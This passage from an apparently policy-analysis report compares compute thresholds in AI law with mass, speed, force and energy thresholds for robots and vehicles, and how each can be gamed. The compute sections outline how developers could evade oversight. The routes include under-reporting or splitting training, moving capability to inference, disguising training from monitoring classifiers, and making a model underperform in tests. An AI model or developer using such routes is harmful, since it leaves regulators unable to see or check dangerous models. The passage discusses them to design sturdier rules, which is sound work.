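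A person on board can take the blame for a system they could not control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had plainly neglected the job, but it was one that people do badly, and Uber had designed it. A legislature that wants someone to answer for a driverless truck can make the company liable without putting anyone in the cab.

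## How do compute thresholds for AI models compare?

A robot's weight does not indicate what its software can do. For large AI models, lawmakers in the EU and three American states instead use a proxy called *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A *compute threshold* is a legal cut-off in that number, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

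### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the computer multiplies something by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

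training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The table compares this with two larger models from 2024 whose developers, DeepSeek and Meta, published the necessary figures.

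| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's example | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | 0.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% |

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama, 671 billion in total, but uses only a small part of them for each token. A regulator who used parameter count to compare the two models' compute would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

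The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also describe an estimate based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed achieved in practice. If 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of that speed, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in total. They reach 10²⁵ operations after 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

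### The laws in December 2026

Under *Art 51* of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act then treats the model as a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

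Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The July 2026 amendments to the Act, available on EUR-Lex, did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. They postponed duties for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

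The American state laws use a threshold ten times higher.

| Law | Threshold | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
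| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ operations | From 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year |

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that a safety framework is a document setting out how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the yearly audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. The dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

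In all three states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York originally used compute to identify these large developers too, but switched to revenue in March 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Revenue reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train the same model as a large firm and have much lighter duties.

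The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer wanted to cheat. Federal policy since then has been voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a June 2026 order under which companies may give the government access to their models before release. The order was prompted by the ability of one model, Anthropic's Mythos, to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the amount of compute used to train Mythos seems to have played no part.

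### The case for counting compute

A company can work out how much compute a model's training will use before it begins, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for months. Regulators would rather measure what a model can do, but developers often discover this only after training the model or even releasing it, when somebody may already have misused or stolen it, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The EU makes use of the earlier compute estimate by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

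Compute is also a number, so it is easier to write into law than "dangerous ability". Ansari adds that large training runs are hard to hide because they draw so much power, and that governments can restrict access to the chips they need.

Belfield also argues that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. Only a few companies could afford the largest training runs in 2024, and each did one or two a year. Compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spent on training, and university groups and small firms would have no obligations. This argument depends on where the threshold is set, however, and Belfield expected lawmakers to keep raising it. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, just above the EU threshold. GPT-4 was then among the most capable models in the world.

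### A threshold that ages in two directions

The EU has not raised its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The law would then cover more than a handful of companies, even though nobody has rewritten it.

According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of today's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the compute of the largest run two years later.

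Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, or in less than four at the slow end of the range. The estimate is based on how well models predict text. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at the same pace, though it would be surprising if it didn't fall at all.

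So as time passes, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are ordinary by the standards of the day and misses more models with the capabilities that originally worried lawmakers. Raising or lowering the threshold can fix only one of these problems.

The European debate has mostly concerned false alarms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. At that level, the law's presumption would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.

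Whether that is a loss depends on the threshold's purpose. If a model is dangerous because it is ahead of what the world has had time to prepare for, the threshold should rise with the leading models, and GPT-4 is now harmless enough to drop. If some ability is dangerous in itself, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain it. Both views seem partly right, which is a good argument for letting the Commission designate models individually.

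The Commission can amend the figure without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change.

### Abilities that training compute leaves out

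A model can also become more capable after the compute count ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify these gains by source, and three of the sources are relevant here.

One is *inference*, the computing done when somebody uses the model. A model that tries a problem many times, or reasons at greater length, often does better. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A model of that size would need over 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 times as many as in the Commission's example. Goemans and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a 2025 descendant of the V3 model in the table above.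 It is still below the EU threshold unless later training tripled the original training compute.

None of the training thresholds counts the compute used for inference, as Ansari (2026) shows. *Beyond Training* suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples and reasons at length. Adding inference to the count would not help much. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 37 billion parameters could make 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, for about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the EU threshold.

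Tools can also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw of the kind attackers exploit. Once someone has worked out a good arrangement of tools, others can copy it easily.

Later training on specialised data can matter even more. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which such training improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, presumably on the narrow tasks the data covered.

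Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with compute thresholds and might welcome rules that also apply to other companies. But they don't ask lawmakers to drop the existing rules, and some of their evidence supports keeping them. Long reasoning did little for earlier, weaker models, and elaborate tools help most when the underlying model is already good. Large training runs therefore still matter, though more as a reason to examine a model than as a measure of what it can do. Ansari similarly calls thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own.

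### Compute and physical thresholds on the five tests

| Test | Physical measures of a machine | Training compute of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rise with harm? | Transferred energy does for blunt blows; weight does so loosely | Loosely |
| Can anyone know it before use? | Weight, yes; the energy of a future accident, no | Yes, even before training |
| Can an outsider check it cheaply? | Weight, yes; transferred energy needs a crash test | No |
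| Is it hard to game? | Not weight, as the many drones just under 250 g suggest | Less so now that developers can shift work from training to use |
| Does it call for oversight that helps? | Often not, because people react too slowly | Usually, though the duties fall on developers only |

The biggest difference between compute and energy thresholds is that transferred energy causes blunt injury directly, while training compute leads to injury only if several other things happen. The compute has to produce a dangerous ability, someone has to misuse it or the model has to go wrong, and other safeguards have to fail. Two models trained with equal compute can differ at every step.

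Few laws use transferred energy as a trigger. Most use weight, which is a poor guide to the harm a truck does to a pedestrian. California's old ban on autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for training AI models both cover things that could plausibly, but won't necessarily, do more harm.

Inspectors can't measure training compute from a finished model the way they can weigh a finished truck. Anyone with the model's files can count its parameters, but calculating the compute also requires the number of training tokens, which the files don't contain. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders can't count the parameters either.

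Regulators therefore depend on figures from the developers, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to verify them. Where a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records could help now. Counters built into the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. Governments can't rely on spotting the data centre either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. By the hardware estimate above, a data centre half that size could train a model past the EU threshold in two months.

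Physical thresholds also stay valid longer than compute thresholds, which need revising even if the original reasoning was correct. An upper jaw broke at about 660 N in the DLR group's data, and the force needed to break one will be about the same in 2040. Lawmakers may still have to revise a force or energy threshold if researchers produce better injury data or if machines move into places with more children.

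Compute thresholds have an advantage on the last test because they trigger work that people can do well, such as testing a model over weeks instead of reacting within two seconds. The four laws in force or about to take effect require testing, written plans, reporting and, in Illinois, an audit. None requires a person to watch what the model does, so these thresholds don't trigger human oversight as defined for machines.

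Of the laws and bills that use compute thresholds, California's SB 1047 came closest to requiring an emergency stop. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit this requirement.

### A light robot run by a large model

Some machines could cause harm while staying below both the physical and the compute thresholds. Suppose a company sells a 30 kg household robot with slow, weak arms that could still hand a guest a bottle of bleach. The robot is far lighter than any weight threshold for vehicles, and it may well stay within ISO's limits for force. If its model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the training took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than 1% of the EU threshold and less than 0.1%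 of the American ones.

A model built only for robots might stay outside the EU's rules on general-purpose models even if it were much larger. According to PPC Land, the Commission's test for general-purpose models combines a compute figure of 10²³ FLOP with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that outputs only joint movements does not obviously do any of these.

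The company might instead adapt one of the leading models, whose developer does have duties under the compute laws. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it to clear a table would almost certainly take far less. The original developer therefore keeps the duty to test the model, though it may never have seen the robot, and the company that built the robot has to meet only the rules for machinery and other products.

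Those tests may also be designed for the wrong kind of harm. The American laws define catastrophic risk by figures such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A robot that scalds one child falls far below those figures, so a developer could comply fully without considering that risk. The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader but still concerns large-scale harm.

Goemans and colleagues expect a model's risks to change once it controls a physical machine, and suggest dividing responsibility among the companies in the supply chain. That seems better than lowering either threshold. A weight limit of 30 kg would cover many lawnmowers, and a compute limit of 10²² operations would cover small models that are never used in robots.

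Rules that apply to the model are clearly useful when thousands of robots run the same model. One test before release could protect every household that buys one of these robots, provided that the model controls an actual robot during the test.

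## How can each kind of threshold be gamed?

Gaming a threshold means getting under it without making the machine less dangerous. Companies can save money by staying under a threshold, and this is often a good thing. A manufacturer that avoids a speed trigger by building a slower delivery robot also reduces the danger, as lawmakers would hope. But if it instead fits a speed limiter that the buyer can switch off, the robot may pass the speed test and be just as dangerous. The company's motive is a poor guide to whether it is gaming the threshold, because a firm might design a lighter drone purely to escape paperwork and still end up with a safer one.

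### Why products cluster just below a cut-off

Suppose a law requires a supervisor for every autonomous carrier of 500 kg or more, which costs the owner $20,000 a year per machine. A manufacturer with a 510 kg design might remove 11 kg for a few hundred dollars, which its customers would gladly pay. Removing 201 kg from a 700 kg design would mean redesigning it from scratch, so that machine would probably stay as it is. Meanwhile, a 450 kg design could grow to 499 kg without needing a supervisor. Machines would therefore cluster just below 500 kg, with a gap just above it.

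Economists call such a sudden jump in cost a notch. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) measured how car models clustered around the notches in the US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars. The tax rises in steps, so a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owed $4,500 and one rated at 14.4 owed $5,400. Between 1991 and 2009, 150 taxed models had ratings ending in .5, just on the cheaper side of a step, and only 99 had ratings ending in .4. If manufacturers had ignored the steps, the chance of such an uneven split would have been less than one in 1,000. Cars and light trucks not subject to the tax showed no such pattern, so a quirk of engines or of the test is an unlikely explanation.

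Some of these manufacturers made real improvements, such as lighter parts, slicker lubricants or panels that smooth the airflow under the car. But going from 14.4 to 14.5 miles per gallon saved $900 in tax, which was far out of proportion to the roughly five gallons of petrol it saved over 10,000 miles.

Japan's fuel-economy rules made cars more dangerous by encouraging manufacturers to add weight. The target dropped at certain weights, so a manufacturer could meet it by making a car heavier. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that manufacturers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kg on average. If one of two 1,200 kg cars gains 110 kg, the other's change of speed in a collision rises by about 4%, and its driver's risk of death rises by about 19% under Joksch's fourth-power rule. Ito and Sallee put the total cost of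 the extra weight at roughly $1 billion a year.

Their method compares the actual distribution of weights with the smooth one they would expect without the steps. A regulator could do the same with registration data. A spike just below a trigger would be good evidence that companies had redesigned their machines to avoid it, but it would not show that the machines were still as dangerous as before.

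Companies can also move a product into another legal category. Sallee and Slemrod mention that Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, which led to a three-wheeled "motorcycle" with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed panel trucks less than cars, and manufacturers soon offered panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats. An oversight law limited to "delivery robots" could well lead to similar redesigns.

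### Mass: 249-gram drones and re-rated trucks

Of the 62 drones that Savas listed, nine weigh exactly 249 g. Only four weigh between 200 and 248 g, and none weighs between 250 and 364 g. Savas focused on drones under 250 g, which may explain part of the gap above the 250 g threshold, but not the cluster at 249 g.

The danger has probably fallen somewhat, because a 249 g drone carries 17% less kinetic energy than a 300 g one at the same speed. But manufacturers also choose the speed, and at the speeds Savas used, the nine drones carry from 8 to 18 J.

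Owners can also add weight after the sale. DJI sells a larger battery for the Mini 4 Pro that raises the drone's weight from 249 g to about 290 g. At the top speed of 16 m/s, this increases its kinetic energy from 32 J to 37 J. Using the battery is legal if the owner follows the rules for the higher weight, but an owner who keeps treating the drone as a 249 g model gains flying time and slightly increases the danger.

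Owners may not need to change a truck to get it under a weight threshold, because most vehicle laws use the weight rating that the manufacturer declares. NTEA, an American trade association for the work-truck industry, has received requests for lower ratings for years. Its *Implications of reducing gross vehicle weight rating* (2014) describes dealers who wanted new trucks rated at 10,000 pounds so that their customers would escape federal safety rules. Its *Rerating gross vehicle weight rating (GVWR)* (2018) describes buyers of used trucks who wanted ratings of 26,000 pounds or less to avoid needing a commercial driving licence. In *Rerating a vehicle to 10,000 pounds GVWR and below*, Raybuck (2022) describes a dealer who wanted a new truck's rating cut from 10,600 to 10,000 pounds to help with driver qualification rules.

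Manufacturers also offer lower ratings themselves. Ford lists a "Payload Downgrade" package for a version of its F-350 truck with maximum ratings of 10,500 to 11,500 pounds. The package comes with a smaller fuel tank. Dealers would therefore already have known how to get a vehicle below the threshold in California's vetoed bills.

A lower rating makes a truck less dangerous only if the owner carries less, and even then the effect is small. In the two-mass model, a 10,600-pound truck that hits a parked 2,000 kg car at 25 mph changes the car's speed by about 17.7 mph, while a 10,000-pound truck changes it by about 17.4 mph.

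A company could also avoid a mass trigger by splitting one load among several machines. For example, it could replace a 900 kg carrier with three 300 kg carriers, which fall below a 500 kg trigger. At the same speed, each small carrier transfers 87% as much energy as the large one to a 75 kg pedestrian who is free to move, as most are. If each small carrier hits people as often as the large one did, these pedestrians absorb about 2.6 times as much energy in total, even though the company has complied with the law. For people pinned against a wall, each accident involves a third of the energy, but there are three times as many accidents, so the total is unchanged.

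### Speed: limits that software can lift

A software speed limit makes a machine safer only while the limit is on. If a 54 kg delivery robot can switch from Washington's sidewalk limit of 6 mph to Pennsylvania's 12 mph, changing that one setting quadruples its maximum kinetic energy to about 780 J.

In a close parallel from the American car market, some cars with manual gearboxes have a "skip shift" feature, which forces the driver from first gear straight into fourth at certain speeds. According to Sallee and Slemrod, people widely believe that manufacturers install it to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax, and other companies sell kits that claim to disable it. A buyer who fits such a kit keeps the lower tax but presumably burns more fuel.

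Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. In 2015, American regulators reported that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A robot maker could in principle do the same with software that moves the arm gently whenever it detects a measuring instrument.

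A limit that can be switched on and off can still reduce the danger. European rules let heavier drones fly closer to bystanders in a slow mode that limits them to 3 m/s, at which a 4 kg drone has only 18 J of kinetic energy. The pilot may fly closer only while the mode is on, so the lower speed limit makes the drone less dangerous when it is near people, provided that the pilot actually uses the mode.

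### Force: a better spot, a softer target

Force readings depend heavily on where the robot makes contact. Kirschner and colleagues measured the force from four robot arms in clamped-hand tests with a 280 N limit. They tested each arm at a central position and at one 10 to 20 cm further from its base, without changing its speed.

| Robot | Force at the central position | Force further out |
|---|---|---|
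| Universal Robots UR10e | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 427 N | 292 N |

Kirschner and colleagues found that three of the four robot arms exceeded the limit at the central position but met it at the outer one. An installer who reported only the outer position could therefore pass three robots that hit too hard at the central one. There is little public evidence that installers select readings this way, but they rarely publish their readings.

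A softer test surface also lowers the measured force. By the spring model, a blow that would measure 280 N on the instrument for a clamped hand would measure about 100 N on the softer spring meant for an abdomen. Padding the robot is different because the padding is still there when the robot hits a person.

Testing a robot arm without its tool and workpiece can also understate the force it exerts in use. If they make up half of the arm's 10 kg effective mass, removing them lowers the measured force on a clamped hand by about 29%. The test also misses any sharp edges they have. Switching to a lighter, rounder tool is a legitimate way to lower the reading.

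### Energy: which speed goes into the formula

Somebody has to choose the speed at which to calculate a machine's kinetic energy, and that choice can change which of two machines looks more dangerous. At the speeds Savas used, DJI's 430 g Mavic Air carries 13.8 J, less than the much lighter Mini 4 Pro. But at its listed top speed of 19 m/s, the Mavic Air carries 78 J, more than twice as much as the Mini 4 Pro at its own top speed.

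Savas had no apparent reason to favour either drone, but a manufacturer would. Testing a drone at three-quarters of its top speed understates its maximum kinetic energy by 44%. Savas sensibly recommends supplementing the weight limit with a new legal class for drones that carry less than 25 J. However, the Mini 4 Pro would qualify at the speed used in the study but not at its top speed, so the law would have to define the speed as carefully as the energy.

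### Compute: copied abilities and missing records

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by splitting or under-reporting its training, by copying abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, or by moving computation from training to use. None of these necessarily makes the model less dangerous. Developers often have commercial reasons to copy abilities into a smaller model, which costs less to run. Only under-reporting is plainly dishonest, so a regulator that looked only for cheating would miss much of the problem.

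Lawmakers can deal with some splitting and copying by counting related work together. A recital of the EU's AI Act adds up the computing used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, also covered models copied from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That minimum would have exempted small projects, but also any dangerous model that was cheap to make.

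Countering under-reporting requires records that the developer doesn't control. Cloud companies already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for these companies to keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations corresponds to about 7 million hours on an H100 chip at 40% of its top speed, so a warning at a quarter of the threshold would come after about 1.7 million chip-hours.

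Such totals cover one provider at a time and leave out developers' own data centres. A shared register could combine the totals from several providers, although customers would worry about who could see it. Regulators could check developers' own data centres by comparing reported training with electricity use, but only roughly, because climate simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power.

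Software can help tell these uses apart. Ansari cites classifiers that used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work, so their accuracy with cooperative customers is weak evidence that they would catch the few who might cheat.

Counters inside the chips could also cover private data centres. In one design Ansari describes, the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The chip already has performance counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari argues that governments only need a counter that shows when somebody has interfered with it, not one that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors use a similar approach. It seems realistic here too, because evidence of tampering would justify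 an inspection even if it didn't show what the developer had done.

Better records don't help when work moves from training to inference, because the training total is then correct. In a later paper, Ansari cites researchers who want regulators to add tests of what the model can do and monitoring after release. The paper examines 20 ways to govern inference, 15 of which use technology already in commercial service. But those 15 are ready only if the company cooperates and users have limited skill, and none of the 20 is adequate against a government that runs a model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting chip-hours does.

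Capability tests would at least remove the benefit of copying or inference work, as long as testers give the model the tools and computing time users will have. A developer could still try to make a model perform badly in a test, so testers need access to the version customers will use.

### What an outsider can check

Physical measurements are easier to check because the product remains available. Anyone with a kitchen scale can weigh a 249 g drone, and police can put a truck on a weighbridge. A crash test is much more expensive, but a rival, a consumer group or a regulator can buy the same model and repeat the test without the manufacturer's records. The repeat test will probably reveal any false figures.

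An outsider can check training compute only through logs, bills and electricity records, some of which may disappear once the run ends. Governments could require developers and cloud companies to keep these records for several years. Even then, an inspector would be comparing documents and relying on at least one of the companies involved to have told the truth.

This advantage of physical tests is weaker for speed and force than for mass, because a software update may change how fast a robot moves or how hard it pushes without changing its weight. A regulator therefore needs to record the software version it tested, and to test again if an update changes how the robot moves.

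### Rules that are harder to game

Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to game a threshold by replacing one large step with a gradual scale. Under California's test-mileage rules, cutting a truck's weight rating from 10,600 to 10,000 pounds reduces the required testing by 450,000 miles. If the requirement instead rose evenly from 50,000 miles at 5,000 pounds to 500,000 miles at 80,000 pounds, the same cut would reduce it by only 3,600 miles.

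A gradual scale doesn't completely remove the incentive. American fuel-economy targets fall smoothly as a car's "footprint", the area between its wheels, gets larger. Ito and Sallee point out that this still rewards manufacturers for building bigger cars. The reward is spread along the whole scale instead of concentrated at a few points. Sallee and Slemrod accept that steps are easier to notice and administer. Some duties can't be scaled gradually, because a truck either has a person on board or doesn't. A law could, however, use a gradual scale to reduce the number of machines that one remote assistant may look after.

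Testing each machine as people will use it would prevent most gaming of force and energy thresholds. The tester would choose the contact position, fit the heaviest battery, load and tool that the manufacturer allows, and run the machine at the highest speed its hardware can reach, unless a proper safety function limits that speed. ISO's specification for contact tests has clauses on contact locations, calibration and instrument placement, but it leaves out who is responsible for the measurements and how to manage the data. A law that relied on it would have to specify both.

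The test result also depends on which machine is tested. According to *Which Vehicles Are Tested*, a page on the US government's fuel-economy website, manufacturers test one representative vehicle for each combination of engine, transmission and weight class, typically a preproduction prototype. A safety regulator would do better to pick a finished machine from a shop or warehouse.

American fuel-economy rules require manufacturers to report every valid test and average the results, so they can't repeat a test until they get a good result and report only that one. For injuries, using the worst valid result would be better than averaging, because someone whose hand is at the central position gets no benefit from a gentler blow 20 cm away.

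A law can deal with split loads by counting linked machines together. American rules for commercial vehicles already do this with trailers. They apply when either the vehicle's own weight rating or the combined rating of vehicle and trailer is at least 10,001 pounds. Automotive Fleet gives the example of a Ford Expedition with a rating of 11,900 pounds, which falls under the rules even when it tows a light trailer. A law on autonomous carriers could add up all the machines that one company uses for the same job in the same place. It would need a minimum weight per machine, or 200 toy-sized robots of 3 kg each would count as a 600 kg hazard.

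Rules against avoidance work best when they don't depend on proving a motive. Work Truck's *Re-rating Gross Vehicle Weight Ratings (GVWR)* (2026) explains that the federal licence rule for heavy trucks uses the rated or the actual weight, "whichever is greater", so an owner who gets a lower rating and then overloads the truck gains nothing if somebody weighs it. In 2002, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA continued to recognise a used delivery truck's original rating of 29,000 pounds, although a company had modified the truck and attached a label with a lower figure. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, says that if someone alters a vehicle to carry more, officers may use its higher actual weight instead of its rating.

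The same approach would suit drones with larger batteries and robots with faster software, since the duty would depend on the machine's present condition. A general clause against changes made "mainly to avoid" a duty could cover tricks nobody has thought of yet. But it could also apply to a manufacturer that avoided the duty by making a safer machine, unless it exempted changes that reduced the danger.

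A second rule that applies below a threshold can also make avoiding the threshold less attractive. Work Truck reports NTEA's warning that moving a new truck into a lower weight range can bring additional safety requirements. A legislature could deliberately create this effect by, for example, requiring softer fronts or better automatic brakes on vehicles just below an oversight trigger. A company that kept its vehicles below the trigger would then save on supervision but spend some of the savings on safety.

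All these rules need inspectors who buy machines and test them. They could start with popular models just below a threshold, because Sallee and Slemrod found more clustering near thresholds among popular cars, where the cost of a redesign is spread over more sales. They should also check accessories, since a speed kit or a heavier battery may come from a company other than the machine's maker.

The less likely cheating is to be caught, the larger the penalty has to be. If an owner saves $20,000 a year by avoiding a supervisor and inspectors catch one offender in 20 each year, the fine must exceed $400,000 for cheating to lose money on average. More frequent inspections would allow smaller fines, and they are much more practical for machines that anyone can weigh than for training runs that finished a year ago.

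## How should a trigger be chosen and set?

The 250 g drone threshold goes back partly to a study of nuclear war casualties, and California probably took its 10,001 pounds from existing truck law. A regulator can do better by starting with an injury and working towards a number:

1. Name the injury and the victim. A law to prevent the deaths of motorists needs a different measurement from one to prevent cuts to kitchen staff.
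2. Pick the quantity closest to the cause of that injury. For a blow to someone who can recoil, this is transferred energy or impact speed. For someone against a wall it is the machine's whole kinetic energy, and for a cut it is the sharpness of the edge.
3. Add exposure, meaning how many people are within the machine's reach and for how long.
4. Set the number from injury data and state the risk it accepts, such as a 1% chance of an AIS 3 injury per impact.
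5. Choose a form of oversight that can act before the injury happens.
6. Let manufacturers prove by test that a machine is less dangerous than the number suggests, as American drone makers can by showing injury equivalence. The test should use the worst conditions the manufacturer allows.
7. Fix a date for reviewing the number.

### A speed trigger for delivery robots

Suppose a legislature wants to protect children from serious injury by delivery robots on sidewalks. Most people hit on a sidewalk can recoil, so impact speed is a sensible quantity to start with. A remote supervisor for each robot is worth the money if

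hits per hour × chance of serious injury per hit × share of hits prevented × value of preventing one serious injury

comes to more than the supervisor's hourly cost. Say a robot hits somebody once in 1,000 hours, a supervisor would prevent half of the hits and costs $30 an hour, and the legislature would spend $1 million to prevent one serious injury. The break-even chance of serious injury is then 30 / (0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000), or 6% per hit.

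In the crash tests with adult and child dummies, speeds below 1.5 m/s carried injury risks of under 5%, but at 3.1 m/s the child's risk of a serious chest injury was 50%. The trigger would therefore be about 1.5 m/s or somewhat higher. Those tests used a single service robot, so a regulator would want more tests between the two speeds, with real delivery robots.

The result depends a lot on how often the robots hit people. If better software cut the rate to one hit in 20,000 hours, the break-even chance would be 120%, so no speed would justify a supervisor for each robot. Supervisors can also prevent fewer hits at higher speeds, because they have less time to react. Steps 4 and 5 therefore depend on each other, and the regulator may have to repeat them. Above some speed, a supervisor will prevent almost no hits, and the law should require automatic brakes or a lower speed instead.

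Regulators mostly lack the figures for exposure. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, notes that the usual statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers (177 worldwide in 2024) but don't record which tasks the robots have taken over. Liu wants companies to report where they deploy robots and for what, mainly so that governments can track the effects on jobs. The same reports could include operating hours and collisions, which would supply the first figure in the formula.

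Liu also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which explains why the review date matters. A new technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change once they are known. A legislature that waits for good injury data may find thousands of robots already on the sidewalks, but if it acts early, it has to guess some of the numbers. Guessing is tolerable if the legislature is committed to checking those numbers. The number of hits per hour needs the most frequent checks, because software updates could change it within months.

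### Europe's method: size, speed and people below

Drone regulators have gone furthest in accounting for how many people are exposed, since a falling drone can hit anyone underneath. In the EU, many operators whose flights don't fit the "open" category assess them with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5 classifies the risk to people on the ground by the drone's largest dimension, its maximum cruising speed and the population density below. The previous version used typical kinetic energy instead of speed and described population density in words rather than numbers.

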